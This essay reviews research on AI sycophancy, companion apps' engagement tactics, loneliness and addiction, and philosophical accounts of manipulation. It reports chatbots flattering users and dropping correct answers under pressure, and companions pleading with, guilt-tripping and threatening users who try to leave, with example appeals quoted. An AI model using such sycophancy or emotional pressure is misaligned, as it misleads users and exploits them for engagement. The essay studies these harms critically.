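Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done, using 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was in the wrong.

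According to the abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but this should read 49 percentage points. On the advice requests, people approved 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. A 49% increase in the usual sense would put the models at only 58%. The models also sided with the user on 51% of the Reddit posts and approved of 47% of the harmful actions, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. The Decoder also reports the models' lead in percentage points, from 38 to 55.

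This average reflects the researchers' choice of posts and replies as well as differences between models and people. From Reddit, they used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate for those posts was zero by design. For the advice requests and harmful actions, they left out replies that took no clear side. The median model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, so the 87% describes less than a third of its replies to them.

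Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that told them they were in the right or in the wrong. In the other, participants discussed a quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table compares people who received agreeing replies with those who received disapproving ones.

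| Experiment | People | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received an agreeing one.

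### What a friendly style added

In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues varied the tone by having GPT-4o rewrite each reply with the same content but "with the tone of a close friend". The warm style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, and it didn't significantly change the effect of the chatbot agreeing with them. The researchers conclude that changing the style is unlikely to solve the problem, so making a chatbot that always takes the user's side sound colder probably won't help.

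Telling people that the reply came from an AI made no significant difference to these two ratings either. People trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed human and rated its replies lower, but it influenced them about as much. Trust is therefore a poor measure of influence. However, agreement had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, so a sober tone might sometimes persuade better than a friendly one.

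The result for tone makes a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one. With about 400 people reading each style, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one of 0.1. Participants also read only a single reply, about someone else's quarrel, so a friendly tone had little time to affect them.

### Agreement compared with what?

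Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval but had no neutral reply, so any difference in how people rated themselves may have arisen because approval raised the ratings or because disapproval lowered them. They explain that a neutral reply is hard to write because people often take one as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the same researchers, did build a neutral chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* reports five studies with 3,075 people, using versions of GPT-4o with identical instructions on tone and formatting. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an additional study of conflicts, with 1,099 people, users of the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more than users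 of the neutral one did, and they were no less likely to consider that person's perspective.

This is compatible with the *Science* experiments, since blaming someone else is different from feeling right or refusing to apologise. But it suggests that some of the gap in those experiments may have come from the disapproving replies. An adviser who tells people they behaved badly may make them more willing to apologise, and an agreeing chatbot never tells them that.

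The tone was not perfectly constant in the 2026 studies either. GPT-4o tends to agree with people even when not told to, so the researchers removed validating and affirming language from the neutral replies in a second step. Removing "It makes sense that you feel hurt" makes a reply less agreeable, but also less warm.

### One-sided facts and pleasant validation

Political conversations provide more direct evidence of what each part of a sycophantic reply does. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The researchers attribute this to the one-sided presentation of facts, whereas validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations. This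 fits Batista and Griffiths's finding that the choice of examples mattered more than enthusiasm in the number game.

It is less clear whether a chatbot that disagrees can undo the effect. According to the 2025 abstract, disagreeable chatbots made people less extreme and less certain. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) summarise the study more cautiously, saying that standard models had no effect and that models explicitly set up to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Disagreement also had a drawback, because participants thought the disagreeable chatbots were highly biased and the sycophantic ones unbiased, and people who think a one-sided source is neutral have little reason to look for the other side.

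This suggests that a dry list of three cafés that broke even by month three could do the café owner more harm than an effusive reply that includes the cost of ingredients. The owner might enjoy the effusive reply more, but would also learn about the mistake.

The tone of a reply can also conflict with its content. *The AI's Poker Face* raises the possibility that a model's manner could make it seem to be on the user's side while it argues against the user's beliefs, and so influence people without their noticing. A kinder version of this idea is that praise makes criticism easier to accept. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this "spoonful of sugar" effect in the conversations they studied and found no evidence of it, though they did not vary flattery on its own.

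### When praise makes agreement look false

In Sun and Wang's experiment on driverless cars, all four chatbots began with a balanced overview, and two of them then shifted towards the participant's opinion. These are the average ratings of how authentic each chatbot seemed, on a seven-point scale:

| | Stayed balanced | Shifted towards the user |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

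When a chatbot changed its position to agree with the user, the change looked insincere if it came with compliments. Without them, it looked more genuine than a consistently balanced view. People who found a chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, so Sun and Wang conclude that agreement lowered trust when it came with compliments and raised it when the wording was neutral.

Participants' comments show how this might happen. A man whose chatbot agreed with him in a neutral tone didn't think it was programmed to agree, and wrote, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". Another, whose chatbot agreed and also gave compliments, compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. By this reasoning, the café owner might be more suspicious of "I'm excited for you! The forecast is right" than of "The forecast is right" alone.

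Praise reduced trust, but the chatbots that complimented people also gave them a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 compared with 3.56), which was associated with greater trust. Agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in the replies.

However, the study is weak evidence about tone. The 224 participants barely noticed the difference between the two styles. For qualities such as warmth and friendliness, they rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 on average and the neutral ones 4.81. The neutral chatbots were also more formal, which may explain part of the result.

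Greater trust also doesn't mean that people changed their minds, as opinions of driverless cars did not change significantly overall. In an exploratory analysis, 73% of people who talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened their initial view, compared with 57% for the neutral, balanced one. But the average change reported with those percentages was slightly larger for the balanced chatbot (0.45 points compared with 0.40), so the analysis doesn't establish that neutral agreement entrenches opinions.

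The *Science* experiments contain a similar hint. Agreement raised people's belief in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm than when it was machine-like, though the difference was barely significant. Overall, Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted agreeing replies 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Different comparisons may explain the apparent conflict with Sun and Wang's result for complimentary chatbots. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with telling people they were in the wrong, which is much less pleasant than hearing both sides of an argument about cars, the alternative in Sun and Wang's study.

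### A gloomy fundraiser

If a pleasant tone persuaded people by making them feel good and trust the system, a gloomy chatbot should be bad at raising money. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 360 people in Britain and the European Union. Each participant spent three minutes with a chatbot that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity and then decided how much of a notional €10 to give. The researchers created eight personalities by making the chatbot optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational.

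Donations did not differ significantly among the eight personalities. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and thought it less trustworthy and less competent, yet they gave very slightly more. That difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), and an earlier study by the same team did not find this effect. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to relieve their bad mood, but they didn't test this.

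Across all the participants, those who trusted their chatbot more also gave more, by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust. But generous people may be more trusting to begin with, and participants trusted the pessimistic chatbots somewhat less but did not give less. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a designer could raise donations by making the chatbot seem more trustworthy.

The experiment didn't isolate tone completely. The chatbots wrote their own appeals, so a pessimistic chatbot could have described a more desperate situation as well as sounded gloomier. Some of the intended personalities were also hard to recognise. In a separate check, only about a quarter of people identified the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive.

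### Accuracy and approval

People who rate a chatbot may prefer a less reliable version. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful, the default version received no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. The first tests had no human participants. A simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to factual questions, and GPT-4o judged the versions' replies to other messages, mostly about personal situations.

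| Version | Correct after pressure | Validated the user | Accepted the user's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 50% | 20% |
| Default | 60% | 78% | 50% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 94% | 72% |

The two sycophantic versions validated people equally often, but the strongly sycophantic one gave up correct answers far more readily. A test that counts only supportive phrases would miss this difference in reliability. On factual questions without pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%, so the instructions had not made the model less knowledgeable.

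Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The objective version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and the strongly sycophantic one scored 4.47. The objective version also scored lower for satisfaction than any other version, and lower for trust than the default. Yet people changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the default, but the overall difference between versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests.

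In a separate study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good with every version. People can therefore rate versions of an assistant very differently even when those versions have similar effects on their opinions or work, at least in short tasks with about 50 people per version.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers over right ones. They also acknowledge that their instructions changed agreement and tone together. People may have disliked the objective version for disagreeing with them, for the way it disagreed, or for both. If the tone was the problem, a developer could close the gap in approval by teaching the model to disagree more kindly, but that won't be enough if people dislike hearing that they are wrong.

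People rated the default version about as highly as the two sycophantic ones. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less interested in using it again. Ordinary assistants may already agree with users and praise them about as much as most people like.

### Beyond a single conversation

These results suggest that content influences what people believe more than tone does, while tone mainly affects whether they like and trust the system and want to use it again. The evidence for these effects of tone is weaker, because several of the studies changed how much the system agreed with people along with its tone, and compliments reduced trust in some conditions.

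A short experiment can also miss effects that depend on repeated use. In the longest of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 1,364 people took part for three weeks, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral version, and this difference grew over time, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. They were no more certain of their views than the neutral group, but they had stronger intentions to act on the advice.

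The sycophantic group also ended up less satisfied with their social lives outside the study, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and a single conversation could not have revealed it. Because the researchers varied how much the replies agreed with participants, the result isn't evidence about tone alone.

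In another of the five studies, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without knowing which was which. About 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People can therefore prefer a system for how it makes them feel even when they don't think its advice is better.

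Such a preference could increase a system's influence without making any single reply more persuasive. Suppose a friendly tone leads the café owner to consult an assistant ten times a week instead of five. If the assistant tends to agree, the owner gets twice as many agreeing replies and may ask an accountant less often. An experiment that gives everyone one reply, or the same number of conversations, can't detect this effect because it holds usage constant.

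Most of these experiments also asked people about their opinions, feelings or intentions. None gave people a wrong answer they could check, in either a warm or a neutral tone, and recorded whether they checked it. The *Science* result for tone is good evidence that a friendly style doesn't greatly change how people judge a quarrel after one reply, but it doesn't show whether that style would make the café owner less likely to recheck the forecast.

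## How do emotional appeals and rewards keep people using an AI product?

Companies that sell AI products have a reason to encourage long and frequent use, because people who stay bring in more money through subscriptions, paid extras and advertising. Some products keep people using them with emotional messages and others with points or surprises, and companion apps may use both.

### Messages that follow a goodbye

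Many people say goodbye to a chatbot even though they could just close the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of the conversations in three collections, and more often in longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, so the software can respond with an emotional appeal to stay.

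To find out how often this happens, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user in six companion apps. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The manipulative share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish from a public benefit corporation, produced none.

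Accounts of this result differ. The paper's closing discussion gives the figure as "nearly half", which doesn't match the paper's own data. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a Harvard VPAL event page about the same research, gives it as "over one-third". Including Flourish would lower the average to 31%. The abstract also refers to "real farewells", although a language model wrote the user's side of each conversation. The audit can't show how often someone who has used a companion for months would get such a reply.

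The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user for an answer (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%) or described holding the user back (13%). A few carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

### What kept people talking

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. The software then told them to choose and send a goodbye. Jessie's reply varied by group, and people could leave immediately or chat for up to ten more minutes.

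The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the same replies, except that the neutral reply was plainer. They then gave a score out of 100 for how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
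| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

People who got the "one more thing" message sent almost 16 times as many further messages as the neutral group. The paper's figure of "14×" seems to count only the increase. Both ratios are large mainly because the neutral group averaged only 0.23 messages, which means at least 77% of them sent none. In absolute terms, the appeal kept people for another 82 seconds.

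Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. The other appeals made people angry, and angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words, many of them probably to tell Jessie off, but they didn't stay longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. In a repeat study with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

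Politeness may also have kept people talking. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after an appeal and found polite replies in 43% of them. One person reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. In Heyselaar's experiment, people were no longer polite to desktop computers, but some evidently still are to a chatbot that claims to need them.

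Participants in the experiment said goodbye because the software told them to, so they probably wanted to leave less than someone who is late for work, and may have been easier to delay. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while the others gave people something to answer. An unemotional reply that broke off halfway might have kept them talking too, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from emotion.

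A message after a goodbye can also be useful. If the café owner signs off and the assistant replies, "Before you go, the forecast leaves out ingredients," the delay is worth it. Jessie's message didn't include the "one more thing," so people had to stay to find out what it was.

### The cost to the company

Needy and coercive messages made people much more inclined to quit, and more likely to say that they would criticise the app to others and that its maker deserved to be sued. The "One more thing" message did not significantly increase any of these reactions, although it was the most effective at keeping people in the chat. A company that tested all five messages would therefore have good reason to choose it.

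De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. But in his own data, people rated the message as significantly more manipulative than a neutral farewell. They seem to have noticed the tactic without minding it much. Noticing may still help, because Harvard VPAL reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

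These drawbacks are also hypothetical. Participants imagined using an app made by a fictional company and read a single exchange, and even the neutral farewell scored 46 out of 100 for intent to quit. The experiment didn't measure whether real customers leave.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers write these appeals into the models' instructions or whether the models pick them up in training. A company can train for longer conversations without specifying a tactic. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues at Chai's developer describe a scoring model trained on users' behaviour to predict which replies would keep a conversation going. The chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention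 by more than 30%. Yet two years later Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. Training for engagement therefore doesn't inevitably produce farewell appeals, since better stories or funnier replies would also keep people talking.

### Sixteen people and their AI partners

Farewell appeals are only one way an AI companion can keep someone using it. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats in a diary study. Six had dated a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, rather than a companion app.

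Many of the companions claimed to have needs. When a man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up comforting it. Another participant's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. A third participant was visiting her human boyfriend when she got notifications from her companion asking why she was with someone else.

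When one participant argued with her AI boyfriend, it would "block" her until she won it back. Making up quickly used up her daily allowance of free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

In the most alarming example, a woman tried to leave a jealous and insulting companion on Character.ai, and it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness. The threat may therefore have come from the character's description rather than from anything the company wanted, but it is no less frightening for the person who receives it.

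Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, which exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships to get them to act in the product's interests rather than their own. Confirm-shaming is an early example. More recently, Character.ai's account-deletion screen warned users in 2025 that they would lose "the love that we shared" (Shen, Huang and colleagues, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, 2026). The company is clearly responsible for that text because the screen shows it to everyone, whereas a plea generated by a model may be an accident of training.

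The diary study shows that these things happen but not how often, because Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants who had posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share. The researchers also say the companions are designed to hold on to users, but they studied conversations, not the companies' decisions. Some of the companions' behaviour was more generous. One told a woman to go out and talk to people, although it added that she would always have it to come back to.

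### Rewards and their timing

A reward that makes someone repeat a behaviour is called reinforcement, and its timing matters as well as its size. Ferster and Skinner mapped the effects of timing in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), mostly with pigeons that pecked a disc for grain. On a fixed schedule, the reward comes after a set number of pecks, and the pigeon tends to pause after each reward. On a variable schedule, the number changes unpredictably around an average, and the pigeon pecks steadily. Animals also carry on for longer after rewards stop if those rewards were unpredictable.

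A companion app could use either schedule. If it sends a new picture after every tenth message and the pictures stop, the user will notice as soon as a tenth message brings nothing. If each message instead has a one in ten chance of bringing a picture, there is a 12% chance that 20 messages in a row will bring none even when the feature is working (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times), so the user has less reason to conclude that the pictures have stopped.

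Points and streaks usually follow fixed schedules. For example, an affection score might go up with every message and unlock a new outfit at a certain level. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes apps in which frequent users can unlock new capacities, and others in which the chatbot seems to depend on a daily visit. Karpas compares companion chatbots to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy containing a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners became attached to the creature even though they knew it wasn't alive.

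Replies can be unpredictable rewards too. Language models choose words partly at random, so the same message may get a dull answer one day and a touching one the next. According to research cited by Shen and colleagues, both this variation and notifications might encourage addictive use.

Shen and colleagues' main finding is that the heavy users they studied were drawn to what the researchers call the "AI Genie", a chatbot that gives them exactly what they want with very little effort. This makes it unlike a slot machine, which usually pays nothing. If people return because the chatbot is so dependable, making its replies more predictable won't help them stop.

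### Experiments with points, streaks and reminders

Some of the clearest experiments on rewards come from outside AI products. For *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing*, the Ontario Securities Commission (2022) gave about 2,400 Canadians pretend money to invest on a simulated trading platform. Those who earned points for buying and selling made 39% more trades than a control group, even though the points were worth almost nothing. Frequent trading usually lowers returns, so the points encouraged behaviour that tends to hurt the user.

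Reminders have smaller effects, at least in language learning. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes software that learned which reminder to send to each Duolingo user and avoided repeating recent ones. Compared with an already strong system, it raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. Even half a percent is valuable to a company with millions of users. The study compared two ways of choosing reminders, so it didn't measure the effect of sending reminders compared with sending none.

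In 2016, the programming site GitHub removed the streak counter from users' profiles without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (2021), Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs found that long streaks then became less common and people worked less at weekends. Days with a single contribution also became rarer, apparently because some programmers had been doing just enough to keep the count going. GitHub removed the counter for everyone at once, so other changes on the site could have contributed, but the findings are what one would expect if the number had become a goal in itself.

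A streak can also backfire when it breaks. In *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2023) showed people records of their own behaviour that highlighted either an unbroken or a broken streak. People were more likely to continue when the streak looked unbroken, even if they had done the same amount. The effect was weaker when people could repair the streak. A learner who misses one day because of illness might therefore give up a language they still want to learn.

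Applying any of these effect sizes to AI companions would be risky. Someone who trades pretend shares for points has no relationship with the platform, while a companion can combine points with emotional appeals. The combination might be more powerful than either alone, or the points might remind users that they are dealing with a product.

### When a reward helps

Rewards can help people do what they have already decided to do. Someone who wants to learn Spanish may be grateful for a streak on evenings when they would otherwise skip practice. The café owner might ask an assistant for a daily reminder to record takings and enjoy seeing a month with no gaps.

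The effect of a reward depends on what the app counts. A language app that rewards words recalled a week later encourages learning, while one that rewards opening the app encourages use, which may not lead to learning. The GitHub result shows how a rewarded activity can diverge from its purpose. An affection score that rises with every message has a more basic problem, because it measures only how much someone uses the product. It would serve a user who wants to chat more with a companion, but few people who feel lonely would describe their goal that way.

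People's goals also change. A learner who has become fluent, or who just wants a holiday, no longer benefits from the threat of losing a 400-day streak. The reward still serves them only if they can pause it or turn it off as easily as they started it.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

Companion apps also seem to relieve loneliness in the short term, which helps explain why people like them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Stefano Puntoni and two colleagues found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People who talked to one every day for a week felt less lonely after the conversations. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit.

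A week is short, and the companion in the experiments made no money from keeping people in the chat. Still, the result suggests that companions can benefit people. Flourish's record in the farewell audit also suggests that a company can offer companionship without pleading with people to stay.

Surveys of regular users are encouraging but hard to interpret. In a survey of student Replika users described by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. People who found it useless had probably stopped using it, so the survey would have missed them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes another survey, of 123 Replika users. Those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal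 symptoms, so the comfort and the dependence may have the same source.

Chen and Hiniker also cite a 2026 randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues in which a relationship with an AI companion drew time and energy away from human relationships, though only for some groups. A companion may help someone who has no one to talk to a good deal, but may leave someone with a partner at home somewhat worse off.

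### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In a longer trial, researchers at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked).

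People used the engaging voice the longest, averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Speaking takes longer than reading, so only the gap between the two voices, about 36 seconds a day, can be evidence that expressiveness matters. But the instructions for the two voices changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded.

Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those with text. People with the engaging voice were the least dependent, which doesn't fit the simple view that more emotional cues make people more dependent. But the differences were tiny, with an estimated effect of 0.11 at most. Comparing people with equal usage also leaves out one way the engaging voice could do harm, since people spent longer with it and longer use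 went with more dependence.

The type of conversation also affected loneliness and dependence. People given personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so people can apparently come to rely on an assistant without discussing their feelings with it.

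The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start. But they didn't randomly assign the amount of time, so a participant whose month went badly could have used ChatGPT more as a result. They write in one heading that daily use "impacts" loneliness, but the trial's design can't establish that.

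Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the trial. Everyone used the chatbot, so we can't know whether the same would have happened without it, and the researchers mention holidays and the season as possible explanations. Most participants had never used a companion app, and they averaged just over five minutes a day, so we can conclude little from the trial about someone who spends every evening with an AI partner.

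### Is it addiction?

Researchers disagree about whether heavy use of a chatbot can be an addiction. Shen and colleagues argue that it can. They analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums and sorted the cases into three types: escaping into role-play, relying on a pretend friend or partner, and falling into endless questions and answers. Users described conflict with the rest of their lives and relapses after trying to stop, both standard signs of a behavioural addiction. In UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Shen says the paper is the first to make "a strong case for AI addiction".

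The posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and are suffering as a result. They are weaker evidence of a disorder, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". That search would have missed people who use a chatbot just as much and are happy with it. A clinician would also need to examine someone, usually over months, before diagnosing a comparable condition such as gaming disorder.

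Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues are much more cautious in a review that Dolan reported in December 2026. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies prove neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction. In psychology, being attached to someone means more than being fond of them. It means wanting to stay close to them, turning to them in distress, feeling safe enough because of them to explore the world, and suffering when separated from them. Frequent use counts as addiction only if the person loses control, neglects other parts of life, or continues despite harm.

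The review's list of studies may be incomplete because it had to be reconstructed after the records of the original search were lost. Better studies might also find the proof that these 12 lack. Other researchers think the concept of attachment already fits, and *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, presents it as the framework that explains these bonds.

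Users' distress when a companion chatbot changes can be read as either withdrawal or grief. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, compares these reactions to withdrawal, but accepts that they may not be clinically diagnosable. People also grieve when a friend moves away, though, and we don't usually call that withdrawal. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users also grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. Such grief is evidence of a bond, but it can't show whether the person had lost control of their use.

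*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is currently no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Hours of use are a poor substitute for a diagnosis. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in how someone copes with distress.

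Emotional appeals and rewards can harm people who aren't addicted. A farewell appeal that delays a healthy adult for 82 seconds takes time they had decided to spend elsewhere, and an argument staged by an AI boyfriend can cost a user money. Companies that already compare versions of their products on thousands of users could learn much more about these harms by turning off farewell appeals or streaks for a random half of their users for several months. They could then ask both halves how they sleep, how often they see friends, and whether they are happy with how much they use the app.

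## When does an emotional influence count as manipulation?

De Freitas and colleagues tested farewell appeals such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" This appeal is easy to call manipulative, but it is harder to say why, because the user can still close the app and can see exactly what is being asked. A friend who begs someone to stay for another drink makes a similar appeal. Philosophers have proposed several features that might separate manipulation from ordinary influence. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects their accounts, and its author, Robert Noggle, defends one of them.

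### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In their view, a manipulator affects someone's decision in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since someone who hears an argument or a threat knows what they are responding to.

The definition fits the experiment that opens Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025). For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words, to see whether this would change the emotions they displayed. It changed them very slightly, and users who felt a little low that week had no way to trace the feeling to Facebook.

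Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can also be open. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father thinks is too dangerous. Her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels, although his tactic is obvious. In another example, an online marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but begins to doubt that she should stay childless.

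Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that these people were not manipulated. On their view, if Janice couldn't resist the guilt, her father coerced her, and if she could, she knowingly acted on a bad reason. But "coercion" seems too strong a word for a guilt trip, and saying that she acted on a bad reason leaves out her father's part in it.

Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride. Under the definition, he is manipulating the buyer if the buyer doesn't notice, but not if the buyer does, even though he acts the same way in both cases. Defenders could count attempts to hide an influence as manipulation, but that wouldn't cover Janice's father, who hid nothing.

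Other philosophers require only that the manipulator's intentions be hidden. Companion apps can fit this definition, because the character seems to want company while the business wants people to use the app more. But a teenager who nags for a new phone can be manipulative without hiding the nagging or its aim.

### Getting around reason

Manipulation might be defined as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking, if such advertisements worked as well as people imagine. Taken strictly, this definition covers very little. It would exclude making a user feel guilty about logging off, because the user still thinks about whether to go. A looser version that covers every non-rational influence is too broad, because it would count graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and wearing a suit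 to an interview as manipulation.

On more recent accounts, manipulation makes reasoning worse without stopping it. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so people fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. This explains how someone can be manipulated into a good choice. A smoker who quits because an app claims that its cartoon pet will die has done the right thing, but not for the sake of their lungs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such accounts still need to specify which reasons matter, since a person's interests, moral duties and current beliefs can all support different choices.

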